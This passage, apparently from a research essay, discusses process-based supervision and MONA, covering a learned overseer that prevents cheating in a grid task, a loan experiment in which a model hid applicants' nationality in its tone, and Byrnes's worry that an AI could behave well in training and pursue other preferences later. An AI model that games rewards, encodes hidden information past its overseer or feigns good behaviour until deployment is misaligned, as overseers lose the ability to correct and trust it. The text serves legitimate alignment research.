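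Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid environment with one that had learned to predict intended and cheating behaviour. The best version never cheated, but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Its training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything also has little opportunity to cheat. It is therefore unclear whether a learned overseer can make MONA both safe and useful.

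### The argument over supervising processes

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought had already made the broader case for process-based systems, whose steps people understand and supervise directly. They argued that supervising the process makes AI more useful for questions such as long-term policy, where results arrive too late to learn from. They also argued that it makes AI safer, because a system can't learn to manipulate a measure of success that isn't used in its training.

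One of Stuhlmüller and Byun's examples is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work before anyone had seen it do so, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. This is a good reason for confidence, but it depends on understanding how the modules fit together as well as approving each one. Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal covers this by treating the splitting of a task as another subtask to supervise.

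OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* makes the related claim that rewarding individual steps trains a model to reason in ways people endorse. The loan experiment shows how this can fail when the final result also earns a reward. A person might well endorse a summary that doesn't mention nationality without knowing how the model will use it.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also foresaw the pressure to train all the parts on the final result. They hoped process-based systems could resist it by rejecting changes that make a component's role unclear. A reader asked why the people running a system would include that safeguard, and thought economics offered more hope, since companies can save money by reusing a general component, such as a vision network, in many products.

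*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) criticises a different version of the idea, which came from Holden Karnofsky and closely resembles MONA. In this version, the AI can think in any way inside a closed environment, and nobody has to understand its thinking. When it proposes an action in the outside world, people sometimes judge the proposal before anyone carries it out. Each judgment trains only the thinking that led to that proposal.

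Byrnes accepts that this solves a narrow problem. Training would no longer reinforce small, unnoticed attempts to gain money or influence that happened to improve results. But Byrnes thinks it could make a very capable AI almost useless, because the AI would learn to propose whatever looks best to the person judging it. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it tempers its bolts at. Someone who hasn't followed the design can't tell whether this question matters more than a thousand similar ones. If an AI asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of the rules, the person judging it can't tell whether it really is.

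Byrnes also thinks the method doesn't remove a larger danger. To win approval, an AI has to predict what people expect to happen, which could lead it to develop preferences about the future beyond its next proposal. It might then behave well throughout training and pursue those preferences later, when one harmful action could be enough.

Byrnes expects advanced AI to learn much as a human brain does, and says that the objections may not apply to language models. The problem of missing context is more general, since it also affected people who judged arguments about film reviews they had not read. Giving the overseer more of the history would help, but it would take more work. Byrnes may also set too high a standard by requiring the overseer to find the one useful proposal among a thousand or a million. When mistakes do little harm, an agent can take a poor step and the overseer can approve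 a better one next. The three MONA experiments don't test this on work as long as designing an aeroplane, since both language-model tasks had only two steps.

### The missing measurement

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of part-to-complete generalization in trained models. The MONA experiments come close, because they show approved steps combining badly, but they don't measure how much approving the steps improved the whole. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid nationality in its tone. They suspect that it already avoided mentioning nationality before this training. If so, the run is a hint that judging the model's summaries had little effect on what it did overall.

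In related work, *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* measured how well models infer what people want from incomplete information, using 64 tasks in software and research.

 

The eight leading models in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) completed 60.9% to 82.8% of the tasks on the first attempt when given every requirement. When they were given only some, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. They still did better than when they followed the incomplete instructions literally, so they inferred some of the missing requirements. For the hypothesis to hold, a planner must make a similar inference from judgments of parts.

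A direct test could use an invented rule, because a model may already know from pretraining that booking 12 tables is rude. Suppose an agent orders supplies for an office and must never use two suppliers from the same town. It could break this rule within one subtask, or by combining two subtasks that each use a single supplier. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Train one copy of a model only on whether the complete order is correct. Train a second copy on this and on judgments of separate subtasks, some of which break the rule. Train a third on correctness and on judgments of complete orders.
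2. Test all three on new orders in which every subtask is acceptable and only the combination can break the rule. Make breaking it the easiest way to complete the order.
3. Have a program count how often each copy breaks the rule.

If the first copy broke the rule in 40% of orders, the second in 25% and the third in 10%, judging the parts would have achieved half as much improvement as judging the whole. Researchers could then repeat the test with more subtasks, larger models and rules about total spending or fairness. They could also add a copy trained with MONA to separate the effect of the judgments from the effect of rewarding the final result. Models that learn single skills often fail to combine them, but that doesn't show whether they would apply a rule about parts to a combination they already know how to produce.

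For more realistic tasks, Mai and colleagues suggest having non-experts judge the parts and comparing the results with what experts would want. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing automated researchers on problems that people solved after the AI's training data ended, so the answers are known but the AI hasn't seen them. Both tests require someone who can judge the whole. Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods that pass such tests on weaker systems may stop working once AI exceeds human ability.
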